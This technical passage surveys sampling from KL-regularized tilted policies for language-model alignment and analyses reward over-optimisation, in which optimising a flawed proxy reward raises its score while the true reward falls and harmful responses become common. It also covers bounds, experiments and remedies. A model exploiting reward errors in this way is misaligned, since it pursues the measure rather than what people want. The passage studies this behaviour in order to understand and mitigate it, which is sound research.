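The relative error in each probability shrinks as 1/n, and KL is quadratic in small errors, so the KL shrinks as 1/n². The upper bound is still correct but gets looser as n grows.

Expected reward converges at a rate of 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the relative shortfall is at most M/(M + n), where M = exp(1/λ)/Z − 1. In the coin example, M is 0.8, so the bound at n = 4 is 17%. The actual shortfall is 8%.

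The same paper compares both forms of best-of-n with the frontier for a model with three responses, whose base probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the frontier until n is about 50. Best-of-4 gains 0.153 at a KL divergence of 0.425 nats, while the tilted policy gains 0.232 at the same divergence. Best-of-4 often returns the second response because it outranks the first, although its reward is only slightly higher. Soft best-of-4 at λ = 0.5 achieves over 99% of the gain possible at its divergence of 0.038 nats, but that gain is only 0.056. Soft best-of-n can come close to the frontier at any n if λ is large enough, but reaching points on the frontier with larger gains takes more draws.

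### How far soft best-of-n moves from the base policy

A developer with a KL budget needs to know KL(π_{n,λ}‖π₀) at finite n. For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL(π_{n,λ}‖π₀) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/λ)) )

As λ approaches zero, this bound approaches log n, which is slightly looser than the log n − (n−1)/n bound for best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches R/λ. This limit can be much larger than the tilted policy's divergence from the base policy, because the bound doesn't account for how likely the base policy is to produce high rewards.

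Phan and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result that doesn't require bounded rewards. For every n,

KL(π_{n,λ}‖π₀) ≤ KL(π_λ‖π₀)

Therefore, if a developer chooses λ to meet a KL budget, soft best-of-n stays within that budget however many responses the developer draws. A small n lowers the reward without increasing the divergence.

They also give an upper bound on KL(π_{n,λ}‖π₀) that a developer can estimate from rewards alone. For each set of n candidates with selection probabilities w, the developer computes log n − H(w), the KL estimate from the earlier frontier procedure, and averages the result over many sets. The bound follows from comparing two ways of choosing from the same candidates, one with probabilities w and one uniform. The KL between these two choices is log n − H(w), and the uniform choice returns an ordinary response from the base policy. By the data processing inequality,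 looking only at the returned response can't increase the divergence, so the average of log n − H(w) is at least KL(π_{n,λ}‖π₀).

Phan and colleagues show that this average exceeds KL(π_λ‖π₀) by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for every n. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess may be closer to 0.15. The table shows the three quantities for the fair coin at λ = 0.455.

| n | Success rate | True KL from base (nats) | Estimable bound | Bound of Aminian and colleagues |
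|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 0.082 | 0.184 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 0.235 | 0.319 | 1.099 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 0.317 | 0.360 | 1.504 |
| 16 | 89.0% | 0.346 | 0.367 | 1.792 |
| n → ∞ | 90.0% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 2.197 |

In simulations by Phan and colleagues, averaging over 16 sets of candidates gave a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 tracked the true average very closely. They also provide a lower estimate, which reweights each selected response against fresh candidates. Together, the two estimates bracket the true divergence. They measure only distance from the base policy, so a developer could stay well within a divergence budget with an n much too small to approximate the tilt.

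### Drawing a random number of responses

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Best-of-Poisson, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces, has one. It draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 responses and returns the one with the highest reward. A response with reward quantile u then has a density ratio of

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

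This comes from averaging the best-of-n ratio, n·u^(n−1), over the random n. The exponential factor makes it close to a tilt by u. The earlier result that its KL is within 0.007 nats of the optimum applies to that tilt.

With μ = 10, the method draws 11 responses on average. It has a win rate of 91.0% against the base policy and a KL divergence of 1.408 nats. The optimal policy with the same win rate has a KL divergence about 0.0001 nats lower. Since μ can take any positive value, the method can also reach divergences smaller than that of best-of-2.

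Rejection sampling from the exact tilt by u also takes about 11 draws here, so best-of-Poisson doesn't save computation. But best-of-Poisson needs only the ranking of the candidates, while rejection sampling needs the value of u for each one, which the developer would have to estimate from further samples.

### Steering a response while it is being written

Choosing among complete responses is especially wasteful when they are long. Suppose a response consists of m independent tokens and its reward is the average of token rewards between 0 and 1. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the number of draws best-of-n needs to raise this average by ε grows as exp(2mε²). A gain of 0.1 over 500 tokens needs at least about 22,000 complete responses, because the average reward hardly varies from one response to the next. Selecting each token from a few candidates would be enough,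 but it requires a reward for every token. In ordinary text, where tokens affect one another, the right score for a token is V.

Sequential Monte Carlo uses an approximation V̂ to guide a group of partial responses. In the simplest version:

1. The base policy extends each partial response by one step, such as a token or a sentence.
2. Each one receives a weight equal to V̂ after the step divided by V̂ before it.
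3. The algorithm draws a new group from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising texts may appear several times and poor ones disappear.

At the last step, exp(r(y)/λ) replaces V̂. The finished group then approximates the tilted policy, and the approximation improves as the group grows, even if V̂ is inaccurate. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies this approach to language models without further training.

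Developers can learn V̂ by regression on the exponentiated rewards of finished responses, or by training it to satisfy the Bellman equation. Zhu and Lu study how accurate it must be. They measure its Bellman error, which is how far V̂ departs from its own average one step later. Small relative errors compound: an error of 10% per step could grow to a factor of about 14,000 over 100 steps, while an error of 1% could grow only to 2.7. If the Bellman error over T steps is at most of order 1/T, and V̂ changes by at most a factor of L per step, they prove that sequential Monte Carlo comes within δ of the tilted policy in total variation with a running time of order

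L⁶ · T² / δ

This reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial in T. The factor of L⁶ can still be too large to be practical, since it is 64 for L = 2 and a million for L = 10. It may also be difficult to keep the Bellman error below 1/T when λ is small, because exp(r/λ) then depends mainly on rare, high-reward continuations.

Markov chain methods start with one response and repeatedly propose a replacement. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, if the proposals are fresh draws from the base policy, the chain moves from y to y′ with probability

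min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/λ))

The base probabilities and Z cancel in the acceptance test, so it uses only the difference in reward. In the long run the chain samples from the tilted policy. If the ratio of tilted to base probability never exceeds M, the total variation distance from the tilted policy after k steps is at most (1 − 1/M)^k. For the model going from 1% to 50% correct, M is 50, and about 230 steps bring this distance below 1%. With proposals from the base policy, the chain therefore needs much the same exponential amount of computation as the other methods.

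Zhu and Lu reduce the computation by using V̂ to write better proposals and Metropolis–Hastings to correct the result. Under the same assumptions, the running time grows as L · T³ and, up to logarithmic factors, as log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. They also prove that using V̂ to extend a single partial response, without correction, can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless V̂ is perfect.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a different Markov chain, based on a 1989 technique by Sinclair and Jerrum, in which the sampler can backtrack as well as continue. Backtracking limits the build-up of errors in V̂ over long responses. According to Zhu and Lu, this sampler's running time is of the same order as that of their corrected method, but it requires a bound on L and the Bellman error in advance.

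### When no efficient method exists

For some tilted policies, no efficient sampling algorithm exists. Zhu and Lu prove that, without guidance during generation, the computation required can be exponential in T, and that an approximate V̂ does not prevent this unless its Bellman error is small.

To see why, suppose the base policy produces each of 2^T bit strings with equal probability, and only one unknown string earns a reward. An algorithm that can learn about the reward only by scoring complete strings must try about half of them on average to find it. A policy that nearly always returns that string has a KL of about T · log 2 from the base policy, so exp(KL) is about 2^T, consistent with the number of samples above.

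Access to the reward function's code does not make sampling efficient in general. Suppose the base policy generates a string of T fair coin flips, and the reward is 1 if the string satisfies a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute. Set λ to 1/(2T · log 2), so that each satisfying string has a weight of 4^T. If a satisfying string exists, the tilted policy returns one with probability at least 1 − 2^(−T). An efficient sampler for every such tilt would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, and with it every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this.

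For diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data by gradually removing noise, whether the tilted policy can be sampled efficiently depends on the shape of the reward. Moitra and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for sampling from the KL tilt when the reward is convex and depends on only a few linear features of the output. They assume exact access to the base model's scores, the gradients of its log density at each noise level. The running time is polynomial in the dimension of the data but exponential in the number of features. The algorithm samples from a mixture of tilts by linear rewards, which are tractable, chosen so that the mixture covers the target. It then corrects the samples by rejection sampling.

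This result for diffusion models depends on convexity. Moitra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even approximate sampling is intractable for a reward equal to a negative quadratic in a single linear feature, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. A penalty on Wasserstein distance makes the same reward tractable, because the optimum can then be found by solving a convex problem for each sample.

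## What happens when the reward is wrong

Every method so far treats the reward as correct, but in practice developers optimise a proxy for the true preference, called the gold reward. When the proxy has errors, training can keep raising the proxy reward while the gold reward first rises and then falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking, and is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

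### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, because tracing this pattern with human judges would have been expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

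With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward gain:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n formula, which the team chose using results for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried were less satisfactory.

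Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.25 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β·d. Both formulas predict that gold reward eventually falls without limit as d grows, so they must fail at some point if gold reward has a minimum.

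Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data raised gold reward substantially, but training for four epochs on the same data didn't raise it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

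Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

Reinforcement learning also took more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak gold reward and to decline from it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. KL therefore can't serve as a common scale for how far different methods have over-optimised. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward much as stopping training early did, although the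 team warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

### Later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula, applied to GPT-4 win rates instead of gold reward, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so long answers were not the only cause.

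Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992), but √(log M) fitted better in tests on the two larger proxies.

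Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in their model, carry no information about any others. If gold rewards are normal, a policy can then gain little more than the best of 2M draws would. The largest useful KL budget therefore grows like log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Because the useful budget depends on the amount of data, a fixed KL budget can't suit every proxy.

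All of these experiments use a model as the gold reward. The proxy and gold models may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that the set-up leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

### How an error changes the optimal policy

Let r be the proxy reward, r* the gold reward and e(y) = r(y) − r*(y) the error. Write π_λ for the policy tilted by the proxy and π*_λ for the one tilted by the gold reward at the same λ. Since exp(r/λ) = exp(r*/λ) · exp(e/λ),

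π_λ(y) = π*_λ(y) · exp(e(y)/λ) / E_{π*_λ}[exp(e/λ)]

The policy developers get is therefore the policy they wanted, tilted again by the error. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Otherwise, the loss of gold reward is

E_{π*_λ}[r*] − E_{π_λ}[r*] = −Cov_{π*_λ}( r*, exp(e/λ) ) / E_{π*_λ}[exp(e/λ)]

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an equivalent formula, written as a covariance under the base policy. The loss is large when the proxy overrates bad responses, and reducing λ magnifies differences in error exponentially.

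Suppose the base policy gives a poor response 50% of the time (gold reward 0), a good one 49.9% of the time (gold reward 1), and a harmful one 0.1% of the time (gold reward −1). The proxy reward equals the gold reward for the first two but is 2 for the harmful response.

| λ | KL (nats) | Harmful responses | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward if r* were optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
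| ∞ | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 6.66 | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 | 1.00 |

Gold reward peaks at 0.88 near λ = 0.37, only 0.5 nats from the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially in 1/λ. This fits the early rows of the table, but the loss can't exceed 2 here, so its growth must level off.

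Best-of-n does much better in this example because its density ratio can't exceed n. Best-of-8 returns the harmful response only 0.8% of the time and has a gold reward of 0.98 at 0.67 nats, well above anything the tilted policy achieves. A policy on the reward–KL frontier for the proxy can therefore be a poor choice for gold reward. Best-of-n is still vulnerable at large n. With 1,000 draws, it returns the harmful response 63% of the time, and its gold reward falls to −0.26.

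### Transferring the guarantees to gold reward

Mroueh bounds the gold gain of the tilted policy by its proxy gain minus a term for overestimation:

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − λ · log E_{π*_λ}[ exp((e − ē)/λ) ]

where ē is the average error under the base policy. To prove this, apply the earlier limit of λ · log Z on the penalised objective to π_λ, using the gold reward, and subtract the base averages.

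For a sub-Gaussian proxy reward, the square-root bound limits the proxy gain. If the overestimation term is also at least δ · KL(π*_λ‖π₀) for some δ > 0, as Mroueh assumes, then

gold gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π_λ‖π₀)) − δ · KL(π*_λ‖π₀)

When the two divergences grow together, the right-hand side rises and then falls, like the fitted curve for best-of-n. But the fall comes from the assumption that overestimation grows with KL, so the result does not explain why proxies overestimate more as KL grows.

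The first bound can also fail to rule out a gain when the gold reward collapses. In the example at λ = 0.1, the proxy gain is 1.48 and the overestimation term is 0.38, so the bound allows a gold gain of 1.10, but the gold reward actually falls by 1.45.

For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's error is at most ε on every response. Gold and proxy gains then differ by at most 2ε times the total variation between best-of-n and the base policy. If ε = 0.2, the difference is at most 0.19 for n = 4 and 0.38 for n = 100. It never exceeds 0.4 for any n, so a proxy this accurate can't cause a collapse. But developers can't confirm that a reward model meets this assumption, because they can test it only on a sample of possible responses.

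A small average error is much easier to verify but much less useful. In the example, the root-mean-square error under the base policy is 0.095 because the overrated response is rare. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the difference in gold reward is at most a constant times this average error. Their worst-case constant is exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute reward. Even at λ = 1, the bound in the example is 2.6, although the actual loss is 0.007 and no loss can exceed 2.

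### Independent errors and heavy tails

Some reward errors leave gold reward unchanged at a given λ. Suppose the error e is statistically independent of the gold reward r* among responses from the base policy. Tilting by exp(r*/λ) · exp(e/λ) then tilts the distributions of r* and e separately. If E_{π₀}[exp(e/λ)] is finite, the resulting policy has exactly the same gold reward as it would without errors at the same λ. The errors only add KL without raising gold reward, because the policy also moves towards responses that the proxy overrates by chance.

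If gold rewards and errors are independent and normal with variances σ² and τ², the gold gain is

σ² · √(2 · KL / (σ² + τ²))

With both variances equal to 1, the gold gain at 2 nats is 1.41 instead of 2.0, while the proxy gain is 2.83. Gold reward keeps rising with KL, but its gain is only half the proxy gain. Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio, σ²/(σ² + τ²), for the expected gold reward of a response with a given proxy score. They conclude that independent normal noise can't explain their curves, because gold reward would never fall under such noise.

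Kwa and colleagues prove a general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When the proxy reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high gold reward, provided gold reward has no upper limit. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more gold reward than the base policy.

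In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of rewards above one million to 10⁻⁵ added about 20 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If that reward is a proxy and the gold reward always lies between 0 and 1, this change can raise the expected gold reward by at most 0.00001. The KL constraint doesn't prevent the change, because the policy barely moves. The penalised objective also has no maximum, since Z is infinite for every λ.

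Best-of-n also fails if the gold reward is bounded and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the gold reward. When a proxy score is very high, almost all of it comes from the error, so the average quality of such responses is close to the base policy's average.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this failure in the Starling scores described earlier, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. Light tails alone don't guarantee safety. The error in the table above never exceeds 3, so its tail is as light as possible, but gold reward still collapses because the largest error falls on the worst response. Ruling out such a collapse requires evidence about how error relates to quality, which a distribution of proxy scores can't provide.

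### Must gold reward eventually fall?

Differentiating the tilted policy's gold reward with respect to s = 1/λ gives

d(E_{π_λ}[r*])/ds = Cov_{π_λ}(r*, r)

Gold reward therefore rises as long as gold and proxy rewards are positively correlated among the current policy's responses. A positive correlation under the base policy guarantees only that the first small step raises gold reward. As λ goes to zero, gold reward approaches its average over the responses with the highest proxy reward. If gold reward exceeds that average at some larger λ, it must fall at some point as λ decreases further.

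*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem on what it calls the inevitability of reward hacking. For best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and similar methods, the theorem states that gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Four patterns would then be possible:

- gold reward always rises;
- it rises and then falls, which is reward hacking;
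- it falls and then rises, which the paper calls reward grokking;
- it always falls.

Despite its name, the theorem does not prove that gold reward must fall, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof of an inevitable decline.

The theorem is also too broad, because it allows any bounded, non-negative gold reward. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected gold reward of best-of-n then changes direction twice. It rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 at n = 45, then climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000 and approaches 1 as n grows further.

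The conclusion does hold for best-of-n with an extra condition. Let G(u) be the average gold reward of base responses at proxy quantile u, and suppose G is smooth. Treating n as continuous and integrating by parts gives

d(gold reward)/dn = ∫₀¹ G′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

Suppose G rises up to some quantile u₀ and falls beyond it. Dividing the integral by u₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign, but replaces uⁿ with (u/u₀)ⁿ. As n grows, the positive part below u₀ shrinks and the negative part above u₀ grows. The derivative can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, and it eventually becomes negative. Under this condition, a decline is inevitable even if the proxy is misleading only for the top 0.1% of responses, though it may take thousands of draws to appear.

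### Finding the stopping point

The same paper introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the setting at which gold reward peaks. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, where the gold scores might come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive to use on every response. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds where the derivative of gold reward is zero. For best-of-n, this means solving

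∫₀¹ G(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and chooses λ instead.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* made the proxy misleading for only the highest-scoring 5%. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. In the runs with reward hacking, the algorithm found the peak in gold reward. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the base policy was the best choice.

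HedgeTune depends on gold scores for the highest-ranked responses, which are the rarest. If the gold reward changes direction more than once as the setting varies, solving for a zero derivative may find a minimum or a lower peak. It is safer to plot the estimated gold reward over the whole range of settings.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a related way to choose between reward models without training policies. The developer scores a batch of base responses with a gold signal and with each candidate proxy, then averages the gold scores with weights exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy's score. This estimates the gold reward that optimizing each proxy would produce. The estimate misses any overrated response that isn't in the batch, and in the example above, 90% of batches of 100 responses would not contain the harmful one.

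### Regret bounds for best-of-n

Regret is the difference in gold reward between a good comparison policy and the policy a developer obtains. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the proxy has a small mean-squared error under the base policy. They show that, under this assumption, best-of-n is generally suboptimal and leads to reward hacking when n is large.

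A short calculation shows why the danger grows with n. Since the density ratio is at most n, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_{π⁽ⁿ⁾}[|e|] ≤ √n · √(E_{π₀}[e²])

Drawing more responses can turn up better ones, but the average reward error of the selected response can also grow like √n. Huang and colleagues propose a version of best-of-n with a chi-squared penalty, which achieves optimal regret under their assumptions. In the special case of right-or-wrong rewards, ordinary best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen.

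Aminian and colleagues compare best-of-n with the best possible policy. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove that

regret ≤ max|e| · (√C + √C*) + 2R · √( ½ · log(1 + (C − 1)/n) )

Here 1/C is the base policy's total probability for the responses that the proxy scores highest, and 1/C* is the same for the gold reward. Unlike the √n bound, this bound decreases as n grows, so it cannot reproduce the rise and fall seen in experiments. The bound for soft best-of-n replaces the maximum error with a softer average of squared errors and adds a term, λ · log C*. They conclude that soft best-of-n has the better guarantee in some cases where the proxy is inaccurate.

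That comparison depends on the form of the bound. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the top-scoring responses gives the best-of-n result with the root-mean-square error in place of the maximum, so best-of-n no longer has the weaker guarantee. Both versions are very loose when the top-scoring responses are rare. In the example with the harmful response, where C is 1,000, the first term is 99 with the maximum error and 3.1 with the root-mean-square error, but the loss can't exceed 2.

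The experimental evidence for soft best-of-n is stronger. Aminian and colleagues gave a small open model prompts designed to elicit harmful text, selected among its responses, and used a language model to judge gold reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reduced this decline.

### Measuring success by win rate

In March 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by changing how it evaluates both policies and proxies. It evaluates a policy by its win rate against the base policy under the gold reward, and a proxy by its pairwise error, the probability that it misorders two responses from the base policy, counting a disagreement about a tie as half an error. Rescaling the proxy changes neither measure, just as it doesn't change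 best-of-n.

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under these measures. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because their assumptions and goal differ. It also fits their experiments, in which well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the chi-squared version in either quality or number of samples. The new paper also proves that the chi-squared version can be arbitrarily worse by win rate.

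The choice of measure matters most when some responses are much worse than others. In the earlier example, the harmful response appears in so few pairs that the pairwise error is only 0.2%, and best-of-8 wins nearly as often as a policy that always gives the good response. If the harmful response had a gold reward of −1,000 instead of −1, the pairwise error and win rate would stay the same, but the expected gold reward of best-of-8 would fall from 0.98 to −7. The paper shows that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward. Win rate is a poor target when harmful events are rare, though it is reasonable for ordinary differences in quality.

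### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider k models drawn independently from the same training procedure, with bounded rewards. The difference in gold reward between the policy tilted by their average and the policy tilted by the procedure's mean reward shrinks like 1/√k. Averaging therefore removes the problem in the limit if the mean reward equals the gold reward, but if the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimum for the biased reward.

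Suppose that each reward model has a 10% chance of giving the harmful response a reward of 2 and otherwise correctly gives it −1. The average over many models is −0.7, so the tilted policy avoids the harmful response. If 90% of the models make the mistake, the average is 1.7, which is higher than the good response's reward of 1, so gold reward collapses as λ falls, however many models the developer adds. Shared mistakes, which earlier experimenters called herding, are likely when developers fine-tune all the reward models from the same base model. The theorem explains that observation, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

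Another approach is to limit how much more likely a response can become. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a version of best-of-n that penalises any probability a policy gives a response beyond M times what the base policy gives it. It proves that this version has optimal regret when measured by win rate and, unlike ordinary best-of-n, does not deteriorate as n grows. If no response can become more than ten times as likely, for example, the harmful response appears at most 1% of the time, no matter how highly the proxy scores it. The limit also restricts good responses that the base policy rarely gives, so the developer still has to choose M.

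A designer can also combine tilting with tempering, which raises the base probabilities to a power above 1 before applying the reward:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^a · exp(r(y)/λ), with a > 1

Tempering makes rare responses even rarer. In the example with a = 1.5 and λ = 0.25, the harmful response appears 0.5% of the time. Gold reward is 0.97 at a KL of 0.60 nats, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary tilt at the same KL. But tempering only delays the collapse, since at λ = 0.1 the harmful response still appears 66% of the time. It also relies on the assumption that rare responses are more suspect than common ones. Long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones, so tempering whole responses would push the policy towards short, predictable answers.

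A developer can address the proxy's errors by stopping after a modest amount of optimisation, gathering new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retraining the proxy and repeating the process. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, k equal rounds would raise the final gold reward by β · d · log k compared with a single round over the same total distance d, if α and β stay constant and √KL adds up across rounds. They did not test this prediction and expected it to fail for very short rounds.

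## Learning the tilted policy from limited feedback

A developer has to infer the gold reward r* from a finite number of ratings or comparisons. Learning theorists model this as a contextual bandit, in which a prompt arrives and the learner gives a response and receives feedback on that response alone. The learner fits a reward r to the feedback and uses the policy tilted by r. How much feedback it takes to bring this policy close to the best one depends on the definition of "best".

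### Regret with and without the penalty

As before, π_λ is the policy tilted by r and π*_λ the one tilted by r*. The penalised regret of π_λ is the gap between the maximum of E_π[r*(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) over π and its value at π_λ. This gap equals λ · KL(π_λ‖π*_λ), by the identity used to derive the tilted policy.

Plain regret ignores the penalty and compares the gold reward of π_λ with the highest possible gold reward. It stays above zero even when r is perfect, because π*_λ keeps some probability on worse responses. In the earlier example, with two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and λ = 0.455, π*_λ gives the good response 90% of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but its plain regret stays at 0.1 per response. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, show that plain regret exceeds penalised regret by at most λ times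 the KL divergence of a reward-maximising policy from the base policy. If the base policy gives the best responses a total probability of p, this is at most λ · log(1/p), or 0.315 in the example.

### Why small reward errors cost little

Suppose the learner in this example underestimates the good response's reward of 1. The table shows the effect, with losses measured relative to π*_λ.

| Learned reward of the good response | Success rate | Gold reward lost | Penalised regret |
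|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.3% | 0.047 | 0.0050 |
| 0.9 | 87.8% | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| 0.95 | 89.0% | 0.010 | 0.0003 |

Halving the error roughly halves the lost reward but cuts the penalised regret to a quarter. The regret falls faster because the policy that loses reward also stays closer to the base model, and the smaller penalty offsets nearly all of the loss.

The same holds for any small error e(y) = r(y) − r*(y). Let π_θ be the policy tilted by r* + θe, which moves from π*_λ to π_λ as θ goes from 0 to 1. The earlier formula for how divergence grows along a family of tilts gives

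penalised regret = (1/λ) · ∫₀¹ θ · Var_{π_θ}[e(y)] dθ

For small errors, the regret is approximately Var_{π*_λ}[e(y)]/(2λ). If no error is larger than δ, the regret is at most δ²/(2λ). It is also at most 2δ, so the quadratic bound is tighter only when δ is below 4λ.

The mean-squared error of a reward fitted to n ratings typically shrinks like 1/n. Reducing a loss proportional to the root-mean-squared error to ε therefore takes about 1/ε² ratings. Penalised regret scales with the mean-squared error divided by λ, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/(λε). For λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the first takes a million ratings and the second takes 10,000.

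Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that this faster rate is achievable. They also proved that some problems need on the order of min(1/(λε), 1/ε²) ratings, so the penalty speeds up learning only when ε is smaller than λ. Earlier proofs gave a slower rate mainly because, after discarding a KL term, they bounded the average error under π_λ and under π*_λ separately, although the two averages nearly cancel. The paper attributes the slower rate to the discarded term, but dropping it only doubles the bound for small errors.

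The faster rate does not carry over to plain regret. To guarantee a plain regret of about ε by this route, a developer has to set λ to about ε/log(1/p). The number of ratings needed, 1/(λε), then becomes log(1/p)/ε².

### Collecting ratings in two stages

The regret formula averages errors over π_θ, but a developer's first data come from π₀. The algorithm in *Sharp Analysis* handles this mismatch in two stages:

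1. Collect about D²/λ² ratings of base responses, which is enough to bring the error on every response below λ. Fit a reward and tilt the base policy by it.
2. Collect about 1/(λε) ratings of the tilted policy's responses. Refit the reward to all the data and tilt the base policy again.

After the first stage, no π_θ makes a response more than e⁴ times as likely as the first tilted policy does, so accuracy on the second batch carries over to the final policy. D² measures coverage by comparing how large the squared difference between two candidate rewards can be on a single response with its average over base responses. If candidates can differ on any one response independently of the rest, a one-in-a-million response makes D² at least a million. For rewards that are linear in d features, D² can be as small as order d.

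The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the gold reward, that rewards are bounded, and that the learner can sample exactly from a tilted policy. The number of ratings needed in each stage is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the learner uses comparisons instead of ratings, both stages need e^B times as many, where B is the largest possible reward, because comparisons between very unequal responses give little information about the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when its reward is higher by 5 and 99.8% when it is higher by 6.

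### Logarithmic regret

A learner that updates its policy after every rating can do without the coverage condition. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to each response's estimated reward, larger where the estimate is more uncertain, and tilt by the total. Over T rounds, the penalised regret adds up to at most order

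d · log(N·T)/λ

where N is the number of candidate rewards. Here d is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a new response can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Previous analyses gave totals that grew like √T.

The bonus helps because, with high probability, it makes e non-negative on every response. The average of e² under π_θ then rises with θ, since its derivative is Cov_{π_θ}(e², e)/λ, which cannot be negative. The regret is therefore at most

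E_{π_λ}[e(y)²]/(2λ)

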